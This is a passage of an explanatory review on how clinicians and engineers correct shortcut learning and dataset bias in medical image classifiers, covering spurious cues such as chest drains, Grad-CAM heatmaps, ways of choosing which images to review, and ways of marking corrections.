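# Human-in-the-loop correction of dataset bias in medical imaging: how clinicians and engineers fix a classifier through annotation

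## How a medical image classifier learns the wrong cues

Human-in-the-loop correction uses clinicians' knowledge of medical images to repair a classifier. A classifier trained on hospital images can come to depend on things that accompany a disease but are not signs of it, such as a tube that doctors inserted as treatment. The underlying fault is dataset bias, a pattern in the training data that leads a model to make predictions that fail on other patients or at other hospitals. To correct it, a clinician looks at which regions of an image drove the model's prediction and marks the regions that should or should not count. Engineers then train the model further on those marks, usually over several rounds.

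### Images, labels and test sets

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each category its developers have defined. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of small numerical filters. During training, the computer compares the network's output for each image with that image's label, then adjusts the filters to reduce the difference. This procedure doesn't refer to anatomy, so the network can learn to use any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not a radiologist would accept it as evidence. Developers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and continue its training on medical images, which is called fine-tuning.

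Developers divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's filters, the validation set to guide choices such as when to stop training, and the test set, held back until the end, to estimate how the model will do on new images. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset that grew into ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays used in much of this research. The paper put about 70% of the images into training, 10% into validation and 20% into testing, and kept all of a patient's images in the same set. Such a test set still comes from the same hospital as the training set, so it reflects the same imaging and treatment practices. Only an external test, on images from a hospital that supplied no training data, can show whether the model depends on those practices.

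One X-ray often shows several findings. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the report describes fluid around the right lung and a hazy or partly collapsed area at the base of the left one, and the X-ray is labelled with effusion, infiltration and atelectasis. A multi-label classifier therefore makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each finding, and its probabilities need not add up to one. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a system that lets physicians correct a classifier by drawing on its images, uses this kind of classifier.

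Suppose researchers score such a model on 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The model flags 80 images, 40 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 80, or 0.50.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model flags: 40 of 50, or 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of images without the finding that the model leaves alone: 910 of 950, or 0.96.
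- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 950 of 1,000, or 0.95.

A model that never flagged anything would also have an accuracy of 0.95 while missing all 50 patients. Shi and colleagues leave out accuracy and specificity because the common "no" answers inflate both. They report precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is 0.62 here.

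All of these figures depend on the probability at which the model flags an image, but the AUC does not. Pairing each of the 50 X-rays that show a pneumothorax with each of the 950 that do not gives 47,500 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the image with the disease. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 0.90 means the model orders 42,750 of the pairs correctly.

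The labels are a weak point. Software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from radiologists' written reports. When Wang and colleagues compared its output with 900 reports that two people had marked by hand, precision and recall were both 94.4%. Those figures measure agreement with the reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody verified the labels image by image. Some images are labeled positive even though the patient had already received treatment. This matters in the best-known case of a model learning the wrong cue.

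### Spurious cues

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three problems: dependence on spurious cues, training data in which some findings are rare or correlated with others, and unequal accuracy across groups of patients. A spurious cue is an image feature that correlates with a label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Related terms include shortcuts, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

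Doctors treat a pneumothorax by letting the air out through a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model performed worse on the cases where a missed diagnosis would do more harm.

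Treated and untreated cases may differ in other ways, so that gap alone does not prove that the network detects drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) added more direct evidence. Its models gave higher pneumothorax probabilities to images with a drain across datasets and in both sexes, even when the patient had no pneumothorax. The drain is still a standard test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tries a remedy on training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax images contain a drain.

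Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe on pictures of the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink. Specificity was 84.1% without ink and 45.8% with it, as false alarms among the 107 harmless moles rose from 17 to 58. Cropping out the ink reduced them to 3. Because the lesions were the same, the ink is by far the most likely cause. The study tentatively suggests that the classifier learned to associate ink with melanoma because inked lesions were over-represented among the melanomas in its training data.

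A cue can also be spread over the whole picture. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%). Ranking the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test images by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.

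The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on both sites reached an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH, and 0.815 on external images from Indiana. Much of the combined AUC evidently came from distinguishing between the hospitals. The Indiana figure is imprecise, since only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia, but a further experiment supports the same interpretation. Zech and colleagues drew training groups of equal size and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites. With 5% pneumonia at each site, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641, so a developer who looked only at the internal test would have chosen the model that performed worse in Indiana.

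The model could identify the hospital partly from a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. A clinician could outline that token and mark it as irrelevant. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 squares, the model could identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence from any one of 36 squares, on average. An outline that excluded all of those squares would also exclude most of the lungs.

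COVID-19 classifiers later had a similar problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models with high internal scores lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Training on images from a single region, which the researchers had expected to help, did not prevent the drop.

### Rare findings and findings that occur together

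Shi and colleagues use "bias" to mean two problems, label imbalance and label co-occurrence. Label imbalance means some findings have far more training images than others. Label co-occurrence means two findings often appear in the same image, so a model may confuse them. ChestX-ray14 has both problems. It holds 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings, and 60,412 of the images show none of the 14. The counts below for six of the findings come from Wang and colleagues.

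| Finding | Images | Images that also show another finding |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 19,871 | 10,319 (52%) |
| Effusion | 13,307 | 9,348 (70%) |
| Pneumothorax | 5,298 | 3,099 (58%) |
| Pleural thickening | 3,385 | 2,258 (67%) |
| Pneumonia | 1,353 | 1,046 (77%) |
| Hernia | 227 | 117 (52%) |

Infiltration is nearly 90 times as common as hernia. A model that always predicted "no hernia" would be right for 99.8% of the images, so learning what a hernia looks like would barely reduce the training error. However, in the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published with the dataset, hernia had the highest AUC of all 14 findings, at 0.87, and infiltration had one of the lowest, at 0.66. The test set contained a fifth of the data, so the hernia figure is based on perhaps 45 cases and could be imprecise. Still, how distinctive a finding looks and how consistently radiologists name it in their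 reports may matter as much as the number of examples.

A classifier can also confuse findings that often occur together. Shi and colleagues count 4,000 images with both effusion and infiltration, which is 30% of all the effusion images. A model can lower its error on effusion by responding to the infiltration beside it. Shi and colleagues compare this to a photo classifier that labels a ball as a dog because dogs and balls often appear together. Unlike a chest drain, infiltration is real disease, so a physician would want the model to count it towards the right label rather than ignore it. This requires annotations that show which region belongs to which finding.

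### Unequal accuracy across patient groups

A classifier can also perform worse for women than for men, or for one ethnic group than for another. A spurious cue sometimes causes the gap. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, explain that a model that depends on a cue linked to sex or race will perform unequally across those groups. To test for this effect, *Slicing Through Bias* measured AUC separately for men and women, once with the natural frequency of chest drains and once with drains equally common in both sexes. If a gap narrows in the second measurement, drains account for at least part of it.

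Such gaps may arise simply because one group contains harder cases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* guards against this by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group. Comparing groups also requires a record of who belongs to each one. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this standard audit cannot detect a cause that is missing from the records, such as a subtle property of the image signal. Achara and colleagues report that networks can also predict sex and race from scans in which clinicians see no sign of either. Clinicians cannot mark such cues during annotation. The same paper cites evidence that models often encode a patient's age or sex without this leading to unfair predictions, so finding that information in a model is weak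 evidence that its predictions are unfair.

One model can have all three problems, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the others. More pneumothorax X-rays would ease a shortage of examples, but if four in five of the new images showed a drain, the drain would be as useful a cue as before. Teaching the model to ignore drains doesn't add examples of a finding that has only 227 images. A model could also be equally accurate for men and women while relying on drains to detect pneumothorax in both.

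Many remedies don't need a clinician. Developers can rebalance the training data so that the cue and the disease are no longer correlated, or change the network so that it stores information about the two separately. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) found that the best models in its benchmark combined both measures and resisted spurious cues better than models that used rebalancing alone. But both measures in that benchmark require labels for the cue, so someone has to know about it first. One way to discover it is to examine explanations of the model's predictions.

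### The correction loop

In human-in-the-loop correction, developers train a model, show a person its predictions and the image regions they were based on, collect the person's corrections, and retrain the model. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2015 work in which laypeople adjusted spam filters by correcting the filters' explanations.

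Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, named the method explanatory interactive learning. They started from active learning, in which a model selects the unlabelled examples most useful for training and a person labels them. The person never learns why the model predicts what it does, so Teso and Kersting saw no reason to trust the result. Their algorithm, CAIPI, therefore shows the person both the prediction and an explanation of it. If both are right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. CAIPI also handles a new case, in which the prediction is "right for the wrong reasons" because the explanation points to something irrelevant. The label is already correct, so relabelling can't fix this. Instead, the person marks the irrelevant parts, and CAIPI adds copies of the example to the training data with those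 parts randomised and the label unchanged. The irrelevant parts don't predict the label in these copies, so using them improves the model's predictions less during training.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, extended human-in-the-loop correction to deep networks. In one experiment, they added a small patch to the corner of clothing pictures. The patch's shade revealed the label in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, the network scored 97% in training and 48% on the test. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised the test score to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. A simulated user who never made a mistake supplied the corrections, so these results are close to a best case.

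Schramowski and colleagues' main experiment used a real cue. They trained a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using images that recorded many wavelengths of light. The network was 99% accurate, which seemed too good for such a hard problem. Heatmaps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction, showed that for infected leaves the network was using the agar jelly under the leaf. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the team retrained the network with a penalty for using it. Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%. They had no test images free of the cue, so they replaced the background in the test images with average values. With one choice of replacement, the correction raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, and with another from 81% to 87%.

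A successful correction can lower the score on the usual test set, because relying on the cue raises the score there too. The correction only partly worked on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, where the network still relied partly on the background whatever settings the researchers tried. The biologist's job was also easier than a radiologist's, because one rule covered every image and the leaf had a clear edge.

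Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that marking explanations takes experts' time and that nobody knew how many corrections a model would need. The method also assumes that the heatmap faithfully reflects what the network uses and that the corrections are right.

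## Finding the images where the model looks in the wrong place

Most systems that let clinicians correct an image classifier show them heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The method works on a wide range of convolutional networks without changing or retraining them. It also takes so little compute that a system can recompute every heatmap after each round of corrections.

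### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

The last convolutional layer of a network outputs small grids called feature maps. Each grid has high values where the image contains a particular pattern, which the network learned in training. Later layers combine the grids into one score per class and discard the patterns' positions. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore use the last convolutional layer, where the patterns already resemble parts of objects and their positions are still recorded.

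1. Choose a class c and run the image through the network to get the score yᶜ for that class, before the network converts it into a probability.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every value in every feature map. A gradient of 0.6 means that a slight increase in the value would raise the score by 0.6 times as much.
3. Average the gradients over all Z positions of feature map Aₖ. The result is the weight of that map for class c:

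   αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aₖ(i, j)

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results position by position, and replace negative totals with zero (the ReLU function):

   Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aₖ)

5. Stretch the grid Lᶜ to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four positions. Map 1 responds to tubes and map 2 to hazy shadows. For pneumothorax, the gradients in map 1 are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, so its weight is their average, 0.5. Map 2's weight is −0.2, the average of its gradients. For effusion, the weights are −0.1 for map 1 and 0.4 for map 2.

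| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Pneumothorax total | Pneumothorax heatmap | Effusion total | Effusion heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The pneumothorax heatmap peaks at the top right, over a tube that a radiologist would recognise as a chest drain. The effusion heatmap peaks at the bottom left. Both come from the same image and feature maps, and only the weights differ. Each class needs its own heatmap because the model may rely on sound evidence for one finding and on a spurious cue for another.

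Step 4 discards negative totals because those positions probably belong to other classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues left them in, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. However, discarding them means a clinician can't see what counted against a finding.

The heatmap is coarse because the feature maps are small. In the two older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues give as examples, the last convolutional layer is a 14 × 14 grid. When that grid is stretched over a chest X-ray 1,024 pixels wide, each cell covers about 73 × 73 pixels. The smooth shading a clinician sees is interpolated between those cells, so a thin drain and the lung edge beside it can fall under the same patch of colour. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps are worse at separating one class from another.

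A heatmap also does not have to cover the whole object. In a test on everyday photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region. Their published error rates imply that the box was inaccurate in more than a third of the correctly classified photographs. Some of those boxes may still be faithful to what the network used, since a network can recognise a dog from its head alone. A slower method, which covers parts of the image and records how far the score drops, gave very similar maps in their example. Whether Grad-CAM is faithful enough to train on is a separate question, and a better heatmap does not necessarily mean that the model works better on new patients.

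### Right predictions with the wrong attention

The images a model gets wrong can be a poor place to start looking for spurious cues. The pneumothorax model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined missed many patients who had no chest drain. Those images contain no drain for a heatmap to highlight, so the cue would show up instead in the heatmaps of patients the model diagnosed correctly.

In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) sort images into a "Reasonability Matrix" by whether the prediction is right and whether the attention (the region that the heatmap highlights) is reasonable. Attention is reasonable if the highlighted region contains enough detail for a person to classify the image and nothing irrelevant to the classification. GRADIA, the training method they built to go with the matrix,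 then fine-tunes the model on the corrected images.

Gao and colleagues tested this on photographs, with a model that classified people as men or women. The task is not medical, but a model can learn a familiar kind of spurious cue from it, such as associating snowboards with men and kitchenware with women. The dataset had 5,000 photographs, half of men and half of women. One annotator judged the heatmaps of the 750 validation images. The totals in the paper imply the following counts.

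| | Reasonable attention | Unreasonable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | Reasonable Accurate: 455 | Unreasonable Accurate: 176 |
| Wrong prediction | Reasonable Inaccurate: 63 | Unreasonable Inaccurate: 56 |

Of the 232 images with unreasonable attention, the model classified 176 correctly. A reviewer who checked only the misclassified images would have missed those 176, about three quarters of the total.

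For each image with a wrong prediction or unreasonable attention, the annotator drew the area the model should have used. In the first study, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of the model on different subsets of these drawings and tested them on another 750 photographs. Three people judged by majority vote whether the new heatmaps were reasonable.

| Drawings used in fine-tuning | Number of drawings | Accuracy | Reasonable attention | Correct and reasonable |
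|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.1% | 45.2% | 40.8% |
| Wrong predictions | 119 | 82.5% | 72.4% | 60.8% |
| Unreasonable attention | 232 | 81.9% | 79.5% | 66.3% |
| Both groups | 295 | 82.9% | 81.6% | 69.1% |

The drawings greatly improved the heatmaps and had no significant effect on accuracy. The study is weaker evidence that the matrix is a good way to choose images, because a fair test would have compared equal numbers of images, and each group here was larger than the one before. Training on the 232 images with unreasonable attention worked better than training on the 119 images with wrong predictions, but it also gave the model nearly twice as many drawings to learn from.

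The second study compared GRADIA with the Attention Branch Network, an earlier method that adds a separate part to the network to produce the heatmap. Accuracy was again similar, at 82.9% for GRADIA and 82.4% for the older method. But people judged 81.6% of GRADIA's heatmaps reasonable, compared with 5.9% of the older method's and 22.9% of those from the same network without human drawings. An automatic measure showed more overlap with the areas people had drawn for the older method's heatmaps than for the uncorrected network's. The older method's heatmaps covered the person well, but 706 of the 750 also included surrounding objects. Measuring only overlap can therefore miss heatmaps that spread beyond the right area.

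The same study tested very small training sets, with drawings for every image and without using the matrix. GRADIA improved the AUC by 7.7% with one training image per class and by 1.9% with 50. Drawings seem to help prediction most when there are few training images.

Fine-tuning made the highlighted areas smaller, and Gao and colleagues saw one clear drawback to this. It helped when the original area included a skateboard or an animal, but when the model had already been using the right place, the area sometimes shrank until a person could no longer identify anything in it. They suspect that this explains why Reasonable Inaccurate images rose from 33 to 94 in the first study. But the total number of errors barely changed, from 134 to 128, so many of the 94 may be images that the model was already getting wrong and now gets wrong with a better heatmap.

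The review was also slow. Each of the three judges assessed 3,000 heatmaps, which Gao and colleagues estimated would take more than eight hours at ten seconds per heatmap. Participants took five days on average. Medical datasets take longer to review because each image has a separate heatmap for every finding. The chest X-ray experiment in MEDebiaser used about 1,100 validation images and 14 findings, or more than 15,000 possible heatmaps. At ten seconds each, reviewing them all would take a physician over 40 hours, and the heatmaps change after every round.

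### How MEDebiaser orders the images

If a system can't show a clinician every image, it needs to rank them. MEDebiaser lets physicians choose among three rankings and also browse the heatmaps for a particular finding. A useful test of any ranking is whether a clinician would see an X-ray early if the model correctly predicted pneumothorax with a probability of 0.98 but the heatmap was concentrated on the chest drain.

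**Prediction confidence.** The system ranks images by how far the model's probability for a finding is from the ideal value. If a patient has pleural thickening and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, that image ranks near the top. This brings up missed diagnoses, including those of rare findings. The drain image would rank near the bottom because its prediction is almost perfect.

**Heatmap concentration.** Shi and colleagues rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so that the ranking reflects the shape of the attention and not the size of the gradients. The system then measures how concentrated the attention is. A score near 1 means that it is focused on a small region, and a lower score means that it is more diffuse. But attention can be concentrated on the wrong thing, so the drain image would score well, while a finding that spreads across both lungs could look suspicious.

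**Co-occurrence dependency.** The experts whom Shi and colleagues consulted believe that a model is more likely to misclassify findings that often appear together. The system turns this into a score for each finding. For finding c and another finding j, it takes the number of images that show both, M(c, j), and computes an inverse frequency:

inverse frequency(c, j) = 1 / (M(c, j) + 0.01)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. The dependency score is the sum of the inverse frequencies for findings that appear with c more often than a set threshold, divided by the sum for all other findings. Shi and colleagues do not publish the threshold. They interpret a score near 1 as a high risk of misclassification.

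The formula can be checked by hand on the paper's ear dataset, which has 3,084 endoscopic images and seven findings. The paper reports how many images each pair of findings shares. The scores below use the published formula and assume that every pair with at least one shared image passes the threshold, though the software may work differently.

| Finding | Findings it never appears with | Most images shared with one other finding | Dependency score |
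|---|---|---|---|
| Otitis externa (inflamed ear canal) | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| Impacted earwax | 1 | 75 | 0.0045 |
| Perforated eardrum | 3 | 8 | 0.0015 |
| Ear-canal tumour | 4 | 6 | 0.0009 |
| Ear-canal foreign body | 3 | 41 | 0.0006 |
| Fungal otitis externa | 4 | 75 | 0.0003 |
| Otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) | 5 | 10 | 0.0002 |

The problem comes from pairs that never occur together, because each has an inverse frequency of 1/0.01, or 100. A foreign body appears with otitis externa in 41 images, with earwax in 26 and with a perforated eardrum in 8, and these three pairs together contribute about 0.19. The three findings that never appear with a foreign body add 300 to the divisor, so the score for a foreign body is 0.19/300.19, or about 0.0006. Otitis externa appears at least once with every other finding, so every term in its divisor is also in the numerator and its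 score is exactly 1. If a pair needed more than 10 shared images to count, the score for otitis externa would fall to 0.10.

Taking the inverse also goes against the experts' reasoning, because a pair that often occurs together contributes less than a pair that rarely does. Fungal otitis externa and impacted earwax share 75 images, more than any other pair in the dataset, yet fungal otitis externa has the second-lowest score. In ChestX-ray14, the score may not rank the findings at all, because every pair of its 14 findings occurs together at least three times. If all pairs pass the threshold, every finding scores 1.

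Even a corrected formula would give every image of the same finding the same score, so the drain image would tie with every other pneumothorax image. The score could help a physician decide to look at earwax before tumours, but it couldn't rank the earwax images.

### Choosing the most typical heatmaps

He, Yang and colleagues (2022) compare heatmaps with each other in *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention*. Their classifier had learned to recognise boats partly from the water around them. They reason that if the same mistake affects hundreds of photographs, correcting typical examples should help more than correcting unusual ones.

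The system fits a Gaussian mixture model to the heatmaps of all the unmarked images. The model has two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, intended to represent right and wrong features. The system then gives each image a log-likelihood, a number that is high when its heatmap is typical of the collection, and shows the person the highest-scoring images first.

He and colleagues compared this rule with random selection and two standard rules from active learning. Entropy selection picks images for which the model's predictions are uncertain. Diversity selection picks images that differ from each other so that together they cover the dataset. They allowed 240 minutes for each rule, and the accuracies below are averages of three trials.

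| Selection rule | Airplanes | Boats | Wearing lipstick | Lipstick, images with heavy makeup removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.2% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 73.0% |
| Random | 88.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 73.1% |
| Entropy | 88.6% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 73.2% |
| Diversity | 88.7% | 84.7% | 83.6% | 73.2% |
| Typical heatmaps | 89.0% | 84.8% | 83.7% | 73.4% |

The heatmap rule gave the highest accuracy in every comparison, but by very little. Its lead over diversity selection on boats was 0.11 percentage points, less than one photograph in a test set of 605. The last column matters most for bias, because the lipstick classifier had learned to use eye makeup and other cosmetics, and this test removes faces with heavy makeup. None of the rules raised accuracy there by more than 0.4 points. Marking the same number of images (2,560) under each rule gave similar results, with 87.4% accuracy for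 the heatmap rule and 87.1% for diversity selection on the airplane and boat photographs. The rule's main benefit may be saving time, since participants in a user study marked its images faster than random ones.

This comparison included no medical images, and the rule could behave differently on them. Drains are so common in the pneumothorax images of ChestX-ray14 that heatmaps centred on them might be ranked early. A faulty heatmap for a rare finding such as hernia would probably count as unusual and be ranked at the bottom. The rule also can't detect whether a typical heatmap is wrong, so if the model is mostly sound, a clinician could spend the session confirming good heatmaps.

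### Combining uncertainty with attention error

Two papers from 2026 measure directly whether the attention is in the wrong place. Both Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026), in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, and Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, give each image x this score:

Score(x) = λ × H(x) + (1 − λ) × D(x)

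H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model is unsure. D is the attention error. It compares the heatmap with a mask, the area that an expert has outlined:

D(x) = 1 − 2 × overlap / (size of heatmap + size of mask)

D is 0 when the heatmap and the mask match and 1 when they don't overlap. λ controls how much each part counts, and both papers use 0.5 or 0.6.

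For example, suppose a model chooses among three diagnoses, with λ at 0.5 and entropy calculated using natural logarithms. On one image it gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and its heatmap misses the expert's mask completely. Entropy is 0.11 and D is 1, so the score is 0.56. On another image it gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its heatmap is nearly right. Entropy is 1.03 and D is 0.1, so the score is 0.57. Entropy alone would rank the confident image far lower, but the combined score gives the two almost equal priority, so the drain image would now rank high.

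Wang, Uddin and Santosh tested the parts separately, training on 680 images chosen by each rule. On brain MRI scans with three categories, accuracy was 58.0% with random selection, 72.3% with entropy alone, 71.6% with attention error alone and 76.9% with both. Both together again did best on chest X-rays, where the accuracies were, in the same order, 45.5%, 48.4%, 49.7% and 52.4%, though a model that guessed among three equally common categories would get 33%. Attention error made more difference to the heatmaps, whose overlap with the experts' masks, as a share of the area covered by either, was 0.46 after entropy selection and 0.59 after attention-error selection.

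These gains are larger than those of He and colleagues, and they come from medical images. The advantage over random selection on brain scans looks solid, since it held up over five training runs. The advantage over entropy is less certain, because it is only 4.6 points on brain scans and the combined method's results had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs.

The results from Uddin and colleagues should not count as an independent replication of the earlier paper. They compare the combined score only with random selection, using 570 images chosen over seven rounds, while the earlier paper used 680 images and four rounds. Yet on both chest X-ray datasets, the accuracies they report for the starting model, random selection and the combined score match the earlier paper's to two decimal places.

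The larger obstacle is that computing D requires an expert mask for every image in the pool before the system can choose any of them. Uddin and colleagues state this requirement and hide only the diagnosis until the system selects an image. In these experiments, "annotating" a selected image meant looking up a mask that already existed. Wang, Uddin and Santosh describe the intended use as choosing from large collections that experts have already marked, for instance to adapt a model to a new hospital with little training. That can save computing time and labels, but a clinician still has to outline thousands of images, which is the problem MEDebiaser tries to solve. A hospital without masks could start with rough ones, perhaps a standard outline of the lungs, but neither paper tests that.

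### Cues that people cannot see

All of these methods rely on a person recognising a mistake in a heatmap, so they fail for invisible cues such as the traces of a patient's sex in a scan. A clinician who sees a heatmap over the lungs has no reason to object, even if the model is using a feature of the lungs that differs between men and women.

Achara and colleagues propose an audit called OSCAR for such cases. It compares the disease model under test with two other models. One predicts the patient's sex from the same kind of image. The other is a baseline that predicts the disease and was trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes.

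1. Make heatmaps from all three models for the same test images.
2. Divide each image into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and rank the regions by average importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one overall ranking per model.
4. Subtract from the rankings of the disease model and the sex model whatever the baseline's ranking predicts, then correlate what remains.

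A high correlation means the disease model relies on the same regions as the sex model, beyond those any model for this disease would use. The researchers then shuffle the regions 10,000 times to see how often a correlation that strong would arise by chance.

To test the audit, Achara and colleagues built an extreme bias into a set of 10,000 chest X-rays. Nearly all the images with pleural effusion came from women and nearly all those without it from men, with 25 exceptions in each group. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one type of network and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another, depending on how they divided the images. The correlation fell towards zero as they added exceptions to the training data. A similar test with Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI gave a correlation of 0.89.

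For one type of network, a small classifier could predict the patient's sex from the internal features of the biased chest X-ray model with an AUC of 0.92, and from those of the balanced model with an AUC of 0.91. This simpler check would have missed the difference between the models because both held information about sex. OSCAR's correlation was much better at showing which model was using it.

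OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation. On face photographs, where the model had learned to link blond hair with women, the map highlighted areas such as the lower face. On chest X-rays, the map was diffuse. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the reason, though they caution that such human explanations may not match how the models work. When they used the maps to reduce the influence of the suspect regions, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 21% to 75% on faces with one of the two types of network. On chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% with that network and fell from 35% to 33% with the other.

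So the audit can find a cue that no clinician would notice, but it may not produce anything a clinician could outline. Someone must already suspect the attribute, it must be recorded for each patient, and every group must have enough patients to train the balanced baseline. The images must also line up well enough that a given square shows roughly the same anatomy in each. OSCAR itself relies on heatmaps, so it inherits their errors. Because its result describes a whole dataset, it can't identify which images to correct. When the correlation is high, Achara and colleagues recommend retraining on more balanced data or adding counter-examples, then running the audit again.

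## Marking the correction: labels, clicks, boxes and polygons

Once a clinician has found a faulty heatmap, they have to record the correction in a form the model can train on. A radiologist who sees a pneumothorax heatmap centred on a chest drain could use any of the marks below, and each gives the model different information.

| Mark | What the model learns from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
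| Corrected label | Whether the finding is present | Where the evidence is |
| Click on a right or wrong region | A place to look at or avoid | The size and shape of the finding |
| Box | The limits within which the finding lies | Which part of the box shows disease |
| Polygon | The outline of the finding | Which features inside the outline matter |
| Brushed region | The area of the finding, even if it is scattered | Which features inside the area matter |

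Correcting the label doesn't help with the drain image, because the label is already right. Outlining the pneumothorax may not be enough either, because part of the drain lies in the trapped air and the polygon can contain it. To exclude that part, the radiologist needs a way to mark a region as wrong.

In MEDebiaser, a physician can also approve a heatmap with one click. The system saves the highlighted area as polygons and uses them in the next round of fine-tuning. This is quick, but it trains the model to match a coarse outline taken from the heatmap instead of one drawn by hand.

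### What a click tells the model

He and colleagues' tool has two kinds of click. A left click marks the centre of a region that the classifier should use. Fine-tuning then penalises the distance between the centre of the clicked points and the heatmap's centre of mass, which is its average position weighted by intensity. A right click rejects a region. The software divides the heatmap into patches, and fine-tuning penalises the total intensity in the clicked patch.

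Left clicks control only the heatmap's average position, which could cause trouble when a finding appears in two places. Suppose there is fluid around both lungs, and a radiologist clicks at the same height on each side, at 20% and 80% of the image's width. The clicks average to 50%, so a heatmap concentrated in the middle of the chest would receive no penalty, the same as one split evenly between the two sides. The radiologist would have to right-click the middle to rule that out.

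### Why a heatmap should not have to fill a box

A box around a patch of pneumonia also contains healthy lung. If training rewards the model for highlighting the whole box, the model learns to treat healthy tissue as evidence. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, therefore require only that the evidence stay inside the box. They rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, keep the values of 0.5 or more, and penalise the share that falls outside:

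penalty = 1 − (retained intensity inside the box / all retained intensity)

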